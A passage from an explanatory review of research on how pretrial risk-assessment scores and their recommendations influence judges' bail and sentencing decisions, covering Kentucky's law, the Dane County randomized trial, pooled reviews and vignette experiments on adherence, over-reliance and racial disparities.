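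A comparison at the cutoff gives a smaller effect. After the law, defendants with 13 points were 12.7 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail than those with 14. Besides the different recommendations, the judge heard "moderate" for one group and "high" for the other, and defendants with 14 points more often had a felony record. But these other differences existed before the law too, when the gap was 6.5 percentage points. Subtracting that earlier gap leaves an effect of about 6.2 percentage points for the recommendation. Only 16 percent of defendants with 14 points avoided money bail, so this is a relative increase of about 40 percent.

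If some judges ignored the risk categories until the law required them to consider them, part of the 6.2-point increase comes from the categories rather than the recommendation. Albright estimated how often judges had used the categories by looking at the cutoff between low and moderate risk, where the category changes but the recommendation doesn't. The jump at that cutoff was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after it, which suggests that judges were already using the categories in about 80 percent of cases. With this correction, the recommendation raised the share without money bail by 4.6 to 6.2 points, or 30 to 40 percent. The correction relies on less than three months of records from before the law, so these bounds are less precise than they look.

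A simpler check supports the same conclusion. Some defendants faced only a misdemeanor charge and had no points on the risk score. Any judge could tell that they were low risk, so judges would have learned almost nothing from hearing their risk category. Before the law, judges set no money bail for 66 percent of these defendants, and the law raised that share by about 15 percentage points.

Albright's explanation is that the recommendation protects judges from blame. In a simplified version of her model, a judge requires money bail when

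chance of misconduct × blame for it > chance of detention × cost of detention

Here "misconduct" means missing court or a new arrest, and the left side is what the judge risks by not requiring money. Suppose the chance of misconduct is 20 percent and the judge would receive 10 units of blame for it, so the left side is 2. If money bail has a 50 percent chance of keeping the defendant in jail, and the judge counts that as a loss of 3 units, the right side is 1.5 and the judge requires money. Now suppose the legislature recommends release and would therefore take some of the blame for a bad outcome. If the judge's share falls to 6 units, the left side drops to 1.2 and the judge lets the defendant go without paying, even though the judge still estimates the risk at 20 percent.

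The evidence is strong that the recommendations affected judges through more than the information they conveyed, but it doesn't show that judges were avoiding blame. Judges may have followed the recommendation because they thought they should respect the legislature's wishes, or because agreeing was a little easier than giving a reason, and either motive would produce the same pattern in the records. Stevenson and Doleac's political explanation for Virginia's sex offender sentences makes Albright's account more plausible, since judges there also seemed to use low scores to protect themselves from blame.

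A written warning about a tool's accuracy could make judges trust its prediction less but still leave them willing to follow its recommendation to protect themselves from blame. The warning could also weaken that protection, because a judge who had read it could less easily blame the tool.

Immigration detention is a parallel case outside the courts. According to Albright, David Hausman found that release rates at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement fell by half after the agency stopped recommending release. The agency changed its risk predictions at the same time, so we can't attribute the drop to the change in recommendations alone.

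### Black and white defendants with the same score

Albright (2024), in an earlier draft of *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that Kentucky's recommendation helped white defendants more than Black defendants. It raised the share without money bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants. These estimates account for the exact risk score, the charge, the judge and the county. When all defendants are included in one calculation, the difference is about 8 points, with a margin of error of about 7 points either way.

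Before the law, Black and white defendants in the low and moderate categories avoided money bail at similar rates. Afterward, white defendants in those categories were about 10 percentage points more likely than Black defendants to avoid it, although everyone in those categories had the same recommendation. No consistent gap appeared among high-risk defendants, for whom there was no recommendation.

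It would be natural to conclude that individual judges applied the recommendation to white defendants and overrode it for Black ones. But a statewide gap can appear even if every judge treats both groups alike, as long as judges in different places respond differently. Take two invented counties:

| | White defendants | Black defendants | Rise in share without money bail, both races |
|---|---|---|---|
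| County A | 950 | 50 | 20 points |
| County B | 600 | 400 | 5 points |
| Both counties | 1,550 | 450 | 14 points for white defendants, 7 for Black defendants |

Neither county's judges distinguish by race, yet white defendants gain twice as much overall because more of them live where judges changed their practice.

Most of Kentucky's racial gap arose from differences in how judges responded to the law. In over half of the state's counties, fewer than 5 percent of defendants are Black, while in a handful more than 30 percent are. When Albright allowed each judge to respond differently to the law, the racial difference shrank by 75 percent, and the rest could have been due to chance. Allowing the response to vary by county gave similar results. Stevenson had also found no change in racial disparities in release from jail once she allowed for different trends in different courts.

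Individual judges may still treat Black and white defendants somewhat unequally, since a quarter of the 8 points is 2 points, and the data are too imprecise to distinguish that from zero. The result can also still do harm, because a Black defendant in Louisville who has to post money is no better off if his white neighbor has to as well.

It is less clear why judges with more Black defendants responded less. Among judges with at least 50 decisions both before and after the law, a 10-point higher share of Black defendants was associated with a response about 4 points smaller. Albright suggests that a recommendation gives judges less political protection in racially mixed places, where the public may watch lenient reforms more closely. She also tested other explanations, including the judge's experience, contested elections, local crime and the judge's record of missed court dates and rearrests.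 None greatly reduced the relationship, but it was no longer statistically significant once she accounted for whether the county was rural. Race and urban life overlap too much in Kentucky to separate their effects with data on 94 judges. The main text of the 2025 version focuses on the effect of the recommendation and has no section on race.

### Introducing a score in Texas

Albright estimated the effect of adding a recommendation when judges already have a score. *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes* (Sloan, Naufal and Caspers, 2018) examines what happens when a court first introduces scores. It uses administrative records from a large Texas county to compare defendants from just before and just after the policy began.

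Sloan and colleagues found that judges released more defendants without requiring money and that fewer defendants stayed in jail before trial. Poor defendants seem to account for most of the change, which makes sense because money bail mainly detains people who can't pay it. Violent reoffending before trial did not rise, although nonviolent offenses may have increased slightly.

Because this is a before-and-after comparison, the same jump could come from another change made at the same time, such as a new jail policy or extra staff to interview defendants. The study also covers only one county, and its comparison is too short to show whether judges returned to old habits, as judges in Kentucky did.

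### Whether overrides beat the algorithm

None of these studies shows whether a judge was right to override a recommendation, because nobody observes what jailed defendants would have done if released. Looking only at released defendants doesn't solve this, because if the judge released people who seemed trustworthy in person, they may be safer than jailed defendants with the same scores.

Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang avoided this problem in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2025) by studying a setting where cases reached judges more or less at random. Each judge therefore saw a similar mix of defendants, so differences between judges in misconduct among the defendants they released reflect the judges' choices rather than their caseloads.

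For example, suppose that among defendants with similar scores, judges who release 70 percent see misconduct by 17 percent of those they release. The rate is 18 percent for judges who release 80 percent and 19 percent for those who release 90 percent. Extending this trend suggests that a judge who released everyone would see a rate of 20 percent, which is an estimate for the whole group, including the people whom other judges kept in jail.

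If a judge releases 80 of 100 such defendants and 16 of those released commit misconduct, the rate is 20 percent, so the judge chose no better than chance. If only 12 do, the rate is 15 percent, and the judge must have noticed something that the score missed.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang used such estimates to calculate the misconduct rate each judge would have had by following the algorithm while releasing the same number of people. Keeping the number fixed makes the comparison fair, because a judge who jails nearly everyone will have little misconduct among those released, whether or not the judge is good at choosing whom to release.

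In a study of 62 judges, about 90 percent did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most of the overrides were no better than random. The other 10 percent, about six judges, did better than the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found evidence, which they call suggestive, that the better judges made more use of relevant information the algorithm lacked and were less likely to overreact to dramatic events. Judges in the study became harsher after police arrested an unrelated local defendant for a violent crime. Albright points out that this harshness could also come from fear of blame, because the public may pay closer attention to lenient decisions after a violent crime. In that case, the judges had become more worried about the consequences of being wrong and hadn't misread the risk.

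The results are the best evidence that most overrides at bail hearings waste the information in the score. But the method depends on the line continuing straight past the release rates judges chose, so the estimate is less secure where few judges release nearly everyone. The method also scores judges only on misconduct, so a judge who knowingly released a sick defendant or a single mother despite a high risk would look less accurate.

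The findings also complicate the case for telling judges to rely more or less on a score. A warning that led to more overrides would probably have worsened the decisions of most of the 62 judges, while strict adherence to the score would have kept about six judges from using what they knew to make better decisions. A rule that treats all judges alike can't serve both groups, and an average across judges would almost completely hide the smaller group's better performance.

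### Would reluctant judges do well to comply?

*What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* (Anwar, Engberg and colleagues, 2024), a report from the research organization RAND, makes a bolder claim in favor of following the recommendations. It compares judges by how often they followed a recommendation to release. About 15 percent of judges did so less than 40 percent of the time, and 22 percent did so more than 70 percent of the time.

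Judges who departed from the recommendation often gave more weight than the tool did to criminal history and the seriousness of the charge. The area a judge represented and the judge's age and earlier occupation helped predict whether the judge followed the recommendation, but half of the variation was unrelated to anything the researchers observed about the judges. A defendant's outcome evidently depends partly on which judge hears the case.

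Judges with high adherence to the recommendations released more than three times as many defendants as judges with low adherence. Yet recidivism rates did not differ between the defendants assigned to the two groups. Anwar and colleagues conclude that more people could go free with no impact on public safety if reluctant judges followed the recommendations more often.

This comparison avoids the problem of looking only at released defendants by counting everyone assigned to a judge, but that alone doesn't make the two groups of defendants alike. Suppose one judge, in a quiet suburb, releases 90 of every 100 defendants, and 10 percent of those released reoffend. Another, in a district with more dangerous cases, releases 30 of every 100, and 30 percent of those released reoffend. Each judge has nine defendants per hundred who reoffend. If the second judge also released 90, and the additional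 people were as risky as those she already releases, 27 would reoffend.

Judges in some areas followed the risk score's recommendations more often than judges in others. Researchers can compare defendants with the same score and charge, but areas also differ in their policing and in the help they offer defendants, such as court reminders or drug treatment. Judges who already follow the recommendations may work where doing so is safe. Their outcomes would show what reluctant judges could expect only if both groups faced similar defendants under similar conditions.

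Even with identical defendants, the judges could differ. A judge who agrees with a recommendation to release may choose sensible conditions and explain them well, while one who complies under pressure might add conditions so strict that the defendant soon breaks them and returns to jail. An order to comply would also bind any reluctant judges in the small group whose overrides beat the algorithm.

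Angelova, Dobbie and Yang's results support part of RAND's conclusion, because they suggest that most judges would make better decisions by following the score. But their comparison holds the number of releases fixed, so it can't show that releasing three times as many people would do no harm.

Kentucky later tried something close to compulsory adherence when it began releasing low-level arrestees automatically, without a judge or any bail. Albright (2025), in *No Money Bail, No Problems?*, found that the program cut total hours in detention by 43 percent. The share of defendants who missed court rose by 3.3 percentage points. Rearrests before trial rose by 0.7 points, which could be due to chance. The rearrest figure fits RAND's finding on safety reasonably well, but a comparison of recidivism rates leaves out the increase in missed court dates. The program covered only low-level cases,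 so its results don't show what would happen if judges had to release more serious defendants.

### Where the studies disagree about race

Anwar and colleagues at RAND found that racial disparities in detention shrink as judges follow recommendations more often, while Albright found that Kentucky's recommendation widened the racial gap in money bail. These findings can both be true because the studies made different comparisons. RAND compared judges with high adherence to judges with low adherence, while Albright measured the gap across the whole state after some judges had changed their practice and others had not. Judges who follow recommendations more closely may treat Black and white defendants more equally, but the state's gap can still grow if those judges mostly see white defendants.

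Adherence is also uneven in New York City. Before a defendant's first court appearance, staff calculate a score for the likelihood that he will return to court. The score leads to one of three recommendations, according to the Data Collaborative for Justice (2025), a research center that studied how often judges' decisions matched them. The tool can recommend release without conditions, recommend against it, or advise the judge to consider all options. Because that last option covers release, supervision and bail, a judge can hardly override it. According to Shang's (2025) summary of the findings in *What's Happening in Pretrial Justice?*, judges did not follow the recommendations consistently, and their adherence differed by race. This does not show whether the tool widened or narrowed the racial gap.

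Before Kentucky's law, judges set no money bail for 31.2 percent of white defendants and 29.8 percent of Black defendants, a gap of 1.4 points. After the law, the gap was 9.3 points. Albright calculates that it would have been 3.3 points if judges had followed the recommendation every time and required money from everyone else. A gap would have remained because Black defendants had higher scores on average and were more often in the high-risk category. Full adherence would therefore have removed most of the gap that followed the law, but left it slightly wider than before judges had any recommendation. It would also have let far more defendants of both races leave jail without paying.

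## A randomized trial in Wisconsin and the pooled studies

Court records seldom show how the same judge would decide similar cases with and without a risk score. Dane County, Wisconsin, which includes Madison, ran a trial to make that comparison. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, a procedure close to a coin toss determined whether the official deciding bail saw the PSA. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call this the first randomized field trial of how risk scores affect judges' decisions.

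### How the trial worked

A judicial officer called a commissioner holds the first bail hearing, usually within two days of the arrest. The commissioner can release the defendant on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or set cash bail. Wisconsin has no commercial bail bondsmen, so a defendant with cash bail must deposit the full amount or stay in jail. The trial excluded people who had already posted bail under the state's standard misdemeanor schedule.

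Researchers at Harvard Law School's Access to Justice Lab designed the trial with the county. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, a set of lecture slides (Imai, 2024), describes how cases were assigned. A clerk numbered the cases in order of arrival, and a computer calculated the PSA for each one. The commissioner received a printout of the scores and the recommendation only in even-numbered cases. This works as well as a coin toss if nobody rearranges the cases. The prosecutor and the defense lawyer also had access to the PSA in those cases, so it could have influenced the commissioner partly through their arguments.

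The main analyses may describe just one decision-maker. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, state that only one judge took part. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) also refer to "the judge", but the trial's final report refers to commissioners in the plural.

These analyses cover 1,891 first arrests, about 40 percent of the cases in the trial. By Imai's counts, 29 percent of the defendants missed court, 28 percent were arrested again and 6 percent were arrested again for a violent crime. The text of a preprint of the paper (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) gives lower rates of 18, 25 and 5 percent.

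### Adherence with and without the score

Because the computer scored every case, the researchers could check how often the commissioner agreed with a recommendation that he or she had not seen:

| Recommendation and decision | Without the score (943 cases) | With the score (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond recommended and given | 510 | 543 |
| Signature bond recommended, cash bail set | 89 | 70 |
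| Cash bail recommended and set | 149 | 173 |
| Cash bail recommended, signature bond given | 195 | 162 |
| Adherence | 69.9% | 75.5% |

Seeing the score therefore raised adherence by 5.6 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 4 points. Most of the agreement between the commissioner's decisions and the score would have occurred anyway. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges who saw the PSA followed it 70 percent of the time, but that figure matches the rate in cases where the commissioner did not see it.

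The overall use of cash bail barely changed, at about 25 percent of cases with or without the score, because two opposite changes offset each other. When the PSA recommended cash bail, showing the score raised the share of defendants who got it from 43 to 52 percent. When the PSA recommended a signature bond, showing the score lowered the share who got cash bail from 15 to 11 percent. The gap between the two groups grew from 28 to about 40 points. In the simple model of reliance, *w* increased while average severity stayed about the same.

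In *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System*, an interim report on the trial's first year, Greiner, Halen and colleagues (2020) found that the type and amount of bail also varied less when the commissioner had the printout. They describe this effect as strong and the shift toward the recommendations as mild.

### Judging decisions when some outcomes are hidden

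Agreeing with the score more often improves judges' decisions only if it leads to fewer mistakes. Ben-Michael and colleagues count a signature bond as a mistake if the defendant then misses court or commits a crime, and cash bail as a mistake if the defendant would have done neither on a signature bond.

The second kind of mistake is visible in the records, but the first is not. Even when a defendant pays cash bail and goes home, nobody learns how he would have behaved on a signature bond. Random assignment gets around this. Here are Imai's counts for new arrests, converted to rates per 100 cases:

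| Decision and outcome | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, new arrest | 22.4 | 21.3 |
| Signature bond, no new arrest | 52.4 | 53.1 |
| Cash bail, conduct on a signature bond unknown | 25.2 | 25.6 |

The calculation has three steps:

1. Compare the visible mistakes. With the score, signature bonds that ended in a new arrest fell by about 1 per 100 cases.
2. Infer the change in hidden mistakes. Chance formed the two groups, so both should contain the same share of people who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. With the score, 0.7 more of these people per 100 cases received one. That means 0.7 fewer must have received cash bail they did not need.
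3. Add the two changes. Mistakes fell by a little under 2 per 100 cases.

The researchers learn how much the number of people who received unnecessary cash bail differs between the groups, but not the number itself. The difference is enough to tell whether the score helped.

The same arithmetic gives about 1 more mistake per 100 cases for missed court dates and 2 more for new violent arrests. All of these changes are small enough to be due to chance. Using a more refined version of the method, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant effect on mistakes for any of the three outcomes.

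The method counts cash bail as correct for anyone who would have offended on a signature bond, even if that person would have offended on cash bail too. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020, published in a journal in 2023), an earlier analysis of the trial by Kosuke Imai and colleagues, tried to account for this. It divides defendants into three groups: those who would behave under either decision, those who would offend under either, and those who would offend only under the more lenient one. This approach needs stronger assumptions because nobody can see which group a defendant belongs to. The paper found that the PSA had little overall effect on decisions.

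### Race and gender

Imai's counts also show how often each group received a signature bond:

| Defendants | Cases | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 400 | 79% | 84% |
| Men | 1,491 | 74% | 72% |
| White | 1,003 | 77% | 75% |
| Non-white | 888 | 73% | 74% |

The gap between women and men grew from about 5 points to 12. Imai and colleagues found suggestive evidence that the PSA led to more lenient decisions for women at every risk level and stricter ones for men with high scores. The PSA does not use gender, so if the effect is real, it must come from how people in the courtroom used the score. But with only 400 women in the sample, a change of this size could easily be due to chance.

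The racial gap shrank from 4 points to 1, but this could be due to chance. Imai and colleagues found no substantial effect on racial differences. Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in the share of mistakes among white, non-white, female or male defendants. These results rule out a very large effect on racial disparity in this court, but not a shift of several points in either direction.

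### The recommendations were harsher than the commissioner

Without seeing the score, the commissioner set cash bail in 25 percent of cases, while the PSA recommended it in 36 percent. In the 284 cases where the decision and the recommendation differed, the recommendation was harsher in 195.

No defendant had bail set by the PSA alone, so Ben-Michael and colleagues had to estimate what would have happened if it had been. When the commissioner gave a signature bond despite a PSA recommendation of cash bail, they could see from the records whether the person then got into trouble. They could not see how people given cash bail would have behaved on the signature bond the PSA recommended, so for those cases they calculated the best and worst results the PSA could have had.

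Even with this uncertainty, following the PSA every time would have led to more unnecessary cash bail, especially for non-white defendants, without clearly reducing the other kind of mistake.

Whether the PSA alone would have been worse overall than the commissioner depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. The commissioner did better on missed court dates if one unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as one missed date, and on new violent arrests if it is at least 0.35 times as bad as one such arrest. Below these thresholds the results were inconclusive. The researchers tried weightings from 0.01 to 100 and found none at which the PSA alone did better.

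Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that an algorithm beat most judges, but they held the number of releases fixed. In Dane County, the harshness of the PSA's recommendations depends on the county's grid, and a more lenient grid using the same scores would have led to fewer unnecessary cash bail decisions. The result is a stronger argument against automatically following Dane County's grid than against showing commissioners the scores.

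### Results from the full trial

The lab finished its final report in January 2024. Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, report results from the whole trial, with two years of follow-up. They confirm that the PSA influenced decisions. Among defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for new arrest, 45 percent received a signature bond when the commissioner had the PSA, compared with 58 percent when the commissioner did not. Cash bail of $500 or less accounted for most of the difference.

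These changes did not improve outcomes. New crimes occurred in 28 percent of cases with the PSA and 27 percent without it. Missed court dates, violent crime, days in jail and racial fairness did not differ significantly either.

Danser and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. One is that the PSA did not predict well in Dane County, where people with high scores for missing court did so only modestly more often than people with low scores. The other is that bail itself made little difference. They estimate that the choice of bail changes the behavior of only about 5 percent of defendants.

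Ben-Michael and colleagues published their paper in September 2025, after the final report, but it uses the interim data. They describe their results as an illustration of the method, not the trial's final analysis. The lab is also running PSA trials elsewhere and plans to report the combined results. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's 2026 review discusses no other randomized field trial of a risk score with judges.

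### What the null result can rule out

The finding that the PSA did not reduce mistakes is weaker than it sounds. With 1,891 cases, the raw counts for new arrests have a margin of error of about 7 percentage points either way. Ben-Michael and colleagues adjust for defendants' records, which should narrow this margin somewhat.

But the PSA raised adherence by only 5.6 points. Even if every extra agreement had replaced a wrong decision with a right one, and no other decisions had changed, mistakes would have fallen by 5.6 points, which is within the margin of error. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the sample reasonably powered, but it could reliably detect only an improvement larger than the PSA was likely to produce.

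The full trial has more than twice as many cases, but still too few to detect small changes in crime and missed court dates. If the PSA changes bail in about 6 percent of cases, and bail affects the behavior of 5 percent of defendants, outcomes would change in only about 3 cases per 1,000. The trial can rule out large benefits or harms, and it gives good evidence that the PSA moderately influenced bail decisions. It can't show whether the changes made those decisions slightly better or slightly worse.

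It is also unclear how far the results apply elsewhere. Judges in the RAND study varied widely in how often they followed recommendations, so a trial with one or a few commissioners could easily have found a much larger or smaller influence. Dane County was already releasing most defendants without cash bail, and it expanded text message reminders for court dates during these years. A score might have more effect in a county that jails more people or does less to help them return to court.

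### Seeing the score in only half the cases

Raji and Liu argue that a trial's design can change how judges respond to a score. Because people like to decide consistently, a judge who gets scores in only half of all cases may ignore them, but might rely on them if they came with every case.

In the simplest version of Raji and Liu's model, the judge follows the score only after the share of past cases that included it passes some threshold. If the threshold is 60 percent, a trial that shows the score in half the cases would find no effect, but the judge would follow the score every time once the court adopted it for all cases. In another version, judges respond less as they see more high-risk predictions, because they can act on only so many. In a third, they respond less as they see the score make more mistakes. Raji and Liu used data from the Dane County trial to simulate different trial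 designs and found that the estimated effect of the score changed with the design.

The simulations show what could go wrong, but they don't establish that it happened in Dane County. Adherence rose there, so the commissioner was not ignoring the score altogether. A county memo, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019), describes a plan to print the PSA for all eligible defendants in custody from January 3, 2020. Researchers could look for the problem by comparing adherence before and after that date. If Raji and Liu are right, adherence should have risen, although the pandemic that began soon afterward would make the comparison difficult.

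Learning from the printouts could also have made the PSA's influence look smaller than it was. A commissioner who has read hundreds of them may notice that a pending charge and a missed hearing lead to a high score, and start to give those facts more weight in cases without a printout. Decisions with and without a printout would then become more alike. Ben-Michael and colleagues try to limit such spillover by using only first arrests, and they cite earlier evidence that one case did not affect the next. Using first arrests prevents the commissioner from remembering a defendant's earlier score, but not from learning which facts generally raise scores.

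A better design would show the score in, say, 20 percent of cases for some judges and 80 percent for others, but it would require many judges. Novelty, however, could have made the PSA look more influential than it would be in the long run. The interim data come from early in the trial, and in Virginia and Kentucky the initial changes faded.

The method for counting mistakes also assumes that the PSA can affect a defendant's behavior only through the bail decision. D'Amour (2025) calls this the "single-blind" assumption in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, a commentary on the paper. But defendants sometimes heard about the PSA. PBS Wisconsin describes a Dane County hearing at which the prosecution asked for $300 in cash from a man with three pending misdemeanor cases. The presiding official called it a close call, ordered a signature bond and said he would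 "go along with the Public Safety Assessment." Hearing about the PSA would bias the results only if it changed how defendants behaved afterward, which seems unlikely to happen often. The hearing also shows how a score can influence a decision when the other facts are evenly balanced.

### What the pooled studies add

Reviews that combine many studies can detect smaller effects than a single trial, but they inherit the flaws of the studies they include. The largest such review, *Impact of Risk Assessment Instruments on Rates of Pretrial Detention, Postconviction Placements, and Release*, by Jodi Viljoen and colleagues (2019), pools 22 observational studies. As Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarize it, courts that adopted risk assessment had somewhat less incarceration and reoffending, with odds ratios of 0.63 and 0.85 respectively.

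An odds ratio compares the odds of an outcome with and without the tool. If a court would jail 50 of every 100 defendants without the tool, an odds ratio of 0.63 means it would jail about 39 with it. If 30 of every 100 would reoffend without the tool, a ratio of 0.85 means about 27 would with it. Viljoen and colleagues call the reductions small, but jailing 11 fewer of every 100 defendants would be a major change for most courts.

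The reviewers rate the pooled evidence as weak because more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. Courts often adopt a risk score as part of a wider effort to jail fewer people, as Kentucky did in 2011, so researchers may credit the score with the effects of the other changes. Dane County's trial avoids this problem because both groups of defendants experienced the same reforms. It found no difference between the groups in days in jail. Much of the pooled reduction may therefore come from the reforms that accompanied the scores.

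In *Disparate Impact of Risk Assessment Instruments* (2024), Spencer Lawson and colleagues reviewed 21 articles on race and ethnicity. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, Lawson's team found little evidence that the tools affect racial and ethnic groups differently, but also few high-quality studies. This is some reassurance that risk scores don't widen disparities everywhere, but a pooled average could easily miss harm in a particular place, such as Kentucky's statewide gap.

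Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing. They did not search the literature systematically and acknowledge that this may have affected which studies they included. The average outcomes in the Virginia study and the Dane County trial support their conclusion. The larger changes that recommendations caused in Kentucky and among high-scoring defendants in Dane County fit it less well.

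### Whether overrides rule out over-reliance

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also conclude that the evidence does not suggest judges rely too much on risk scores. They point out that judges often override the scores and that the influence of Virginia's tool faded over time. The fading influence is good evidence against the specific fear that judges gradually stop thinking for themselves as they get used to a score, but the override rates are much weaker evidence.

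Override rates depend heavily on where jurisdictions set their cutoffs. In Kentucky, the recommendation changed many decisions even though judges overrode it more than half the time.

Over-reliance means giving a score more weight than it deserves, which can happen even when judges often reject it. Suppose a judge's decisions differ from 30 of 100 recommendations, but would have differed from 40 if the judge had not seen the score. If the score changed those 10 decisions from right to wrong, the judge relied on it too much. Averages across judges can also hide a few who almost always follow the score.

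To detect over-reliance, researchers need to know whether the decisions that a score changed got worse. The Dane County trial comes closest to showing this, but its results are inconclusive. When commissioners saw the PSA, they followed its recommendations more closely but did not make measurably fewer mistakes. If Danser and colleagues are right that the PSA predicted poorly there, commissioners should have given it little weight, and they may have relied on it too much even though they overrode a quarter of its recommendations.

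## Experiments that vary the score shown to judges and laypeople

In Dane County, researchers could randomize who saw the risk score, but they could not choose the defendants. In experiments with written cases, called vignettes, they can control both. They can give two groups of judges the same file, add a score to one group's copy, and attribute any difference beyond chance to the score. They can also change one fact about the defendant, such as race or income, and see whether the score then has a different effect. Court records can't isolate the role of income, for example, because rich and poor defendants differ in many other ways.

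These experiments are less realistic than a field trial because the participants' answers don't affect whether anyone goes to jail. Judges are hard to recruit, so several of the best-known studies use laypeople hired online.

### Judges and the defendant's wealth

Skeem, Scurich and Monahan (2020), in *Impact of Risk Assessment on Judges' Fairness in Sentencing Relatively Poor Defendants*, gave 340 judges with sentencing experience a written case about a man convicted of a drug offense. Each judge read one of four versions and chose probation, jail or prison. The versions differed only in whether they included risk information, which described him as medium-risk, and in whether he was relatively poor (a casual construction laborer who had dropped out of high school) or relatively affluent (a computer technician with a degree).

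A summary of the study, Palo Alto University's *The role of risk assessment instruments and algorithms in criminal justice*, gives the chance that a judge chose jail or prison:

| Defendant | Without risk information | With risk information |
|---|---|---|
| Relatively poor | 45.8% | 61.2% |
| Relatively affluent | 59.5% | 44.4% |

Without risk information, judges were more lenient toward the poor defendant than the affluent one, but providing it reversed this pattern. The overall incarceration rate stayed at about 53 percent, so looking only at that rate would have suggested that the information had no effect.

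Skeem and colleagues explain the reversal by the two aims that judges balance, punishing past crimes and preventing future ones. Poverty can make someone seem less to blame for a crime but more likely to commit another. Without a risk assessment, judges may treat poverty as a misfortune that partly explains the offense. A risk assessment turns their attention to future crime, and poverty then counts against the defendant. Skeem and colleagues also suggest that stereotypes led judges to read an identical score as a sign of greater danger when the defendant was poor. Asking judges to estimate the risk as well as choose the sentence would help show whether they changed their aim or misread the score.

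Both explanations came after the result. The researchers had tentatively expected wealth to affect sentences in the same way with or without the risk information. If the four groups were equal in size, each had 85 judges, and the swing of about 30 percentage points has a margin of error of roughly 20 points. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation for the reversal, but the true swing could be much smaller.

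The researchers chose a case that could reasonably lead to either probation or incarceration, because irrelevant facts can influence the decision most in such cases. They warn that the effect is probably weaker in real courtrooms, where judges know more about the defendant, and that it may not appear for other crimes or for low-risk defendants.

### When the score repeats what the file says

Risk information had less influence in a study of juvenile cases. For *What are Judges' Views of Risk Assessments* (2020), Jonnson and Viljoen emailed judges in the United States and Canada a vignette about a teenager who had pleaded guilty to a minor theft. In some versions he had many risk factors, such as truancy, drug use and a suspected gang affiliation. In the others he had few, along with a steady job and a strong attachment to his caregivers. Half the versions also said that staff had used an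 "empirically supported" tool and gave its rating, high or low. Of the 170 judges who took part without payment, 139 passed the attention checks and entered the experiment.

The rating did not measurably change where judges would send the teenager. For the high-risk boy, 56 percent recommended a restrictive placement when they saw the rating and 49 percent when they did not. Almost none recommended one for the low-risk boy, with or without the rating. The rating may have affected the choice of program. For the high-risk boy, 96 percent recommended intensive programming with the rating and 79 percent without it, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Judges also agreed more about his program when they saw the rating.

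In this study, the tool's rating always matched the description, so it was unlikely to change anyone's mind. A judge who reads about truancy, drugs and gangs can conclude that the boy is high risk without a tool. As in the simple model of reliance, a score changes a decision only to the extent that it differs from the judge's own guess. The study also had too few judges to detect small effects, and only about 9 percent of those invited responded.

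In *What's Risk Got to Do With It*, McPhee, Heilbrun and colleagues (2023) studied 309 juvenile court staff. Most were probation officers, and about 15 percent were judges or magistrates. Everyone read about a 15-year-old boy arrested for the first time, for simple assault. The vignette described his risk as low, moderate, high or very high and his race as Black or white, while the rest of the file stayed the same.

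The label strongly affected predictions. On average, participants put the chance of another crime within a year at 17 percent for the low category, 37 percent for moderate and a little over 50 percent for the top two. But individual estimates for the same label varied widely, from 0 to 50 percent for low and from 0 to about 90 percent for high. Two judges who both give a "high" rating full weight may therefore act on very different beliefs about the defendant.

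The label had no significant direct effect on whether participants would revoke the boy's probation and send him to a residential facility after he tested positive for marijuana. Few would have done so under any label, and the average estimated chance of doing so was only 10.5 percent, which left little room for an effect. Participants who thought he was more likely to reoffend were somewhat more inclined to revoke, but this is only a correlation because the researchers randomly assigned the label, not the belief.

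### How professionals take machine advice

In *Law Enforcement and Legal Professionals' Trust in Algorithms*, Kennedy, Tiede and colleagues (2025) tested whether 1,019 people who had worked in law or law enforcement treated an algorithm's advice differently from a person's. The participants included lawyers, paralegals and police, but only about 3 percent had been judges.

Participants read short profiles of eight real defendants from Broward County, Florida, and estimated the chance that each would commit another felony within two years. They then saw a second estimate and could revise their own. The researchers kept the second estimate the same but attributed it at random to an algorithm, an experienced judge or a survey of 286 people. They measured the weight of the advice as the share of the distance that a participant moved toward it:

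weight = change in the participant's estimate ÷ distance from the first estimate to the advice

Someone who starts at 30 percent, receives advice of 60 percent and ends at 40 percent has moved 10 of the 30 points toward the advice, giving it a weight of one third.

In 79 percent of cases, these professionals gave the advice a weight below one half, so they mostly trusted their own estimates. They gave the algorithm's advice about 6 percentage points more weight than the judge's, and the judge's about 12 points more than the survey's. By a second measure, the distance between the final estimate and the advice, the difference between the algorithm and the judge was small enough to be due to chance. The results did not differ measurably between lawyers, paralegals and police, and too few judges took part to analyze separately.

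The algorithm had less influence when the advice concerned punishment. In a cocaine case with a guideline range of 5 to 15 years, participants read that someone had recommended 2 years. They stayed closest to that figure when it came from a probation officer or a prosecutor. An algorithm's recommendation had about as much influence as an experienced judge's, and less than a probation officer's or a prosecutor's. Kennedy and colleagues suggest that people may accept an algorithm's forecast but resist its advice about the right sentence. A prosecutor who asks for leniency may also be unusually persuasive, because prosecutors normally ask for harsher sentences.

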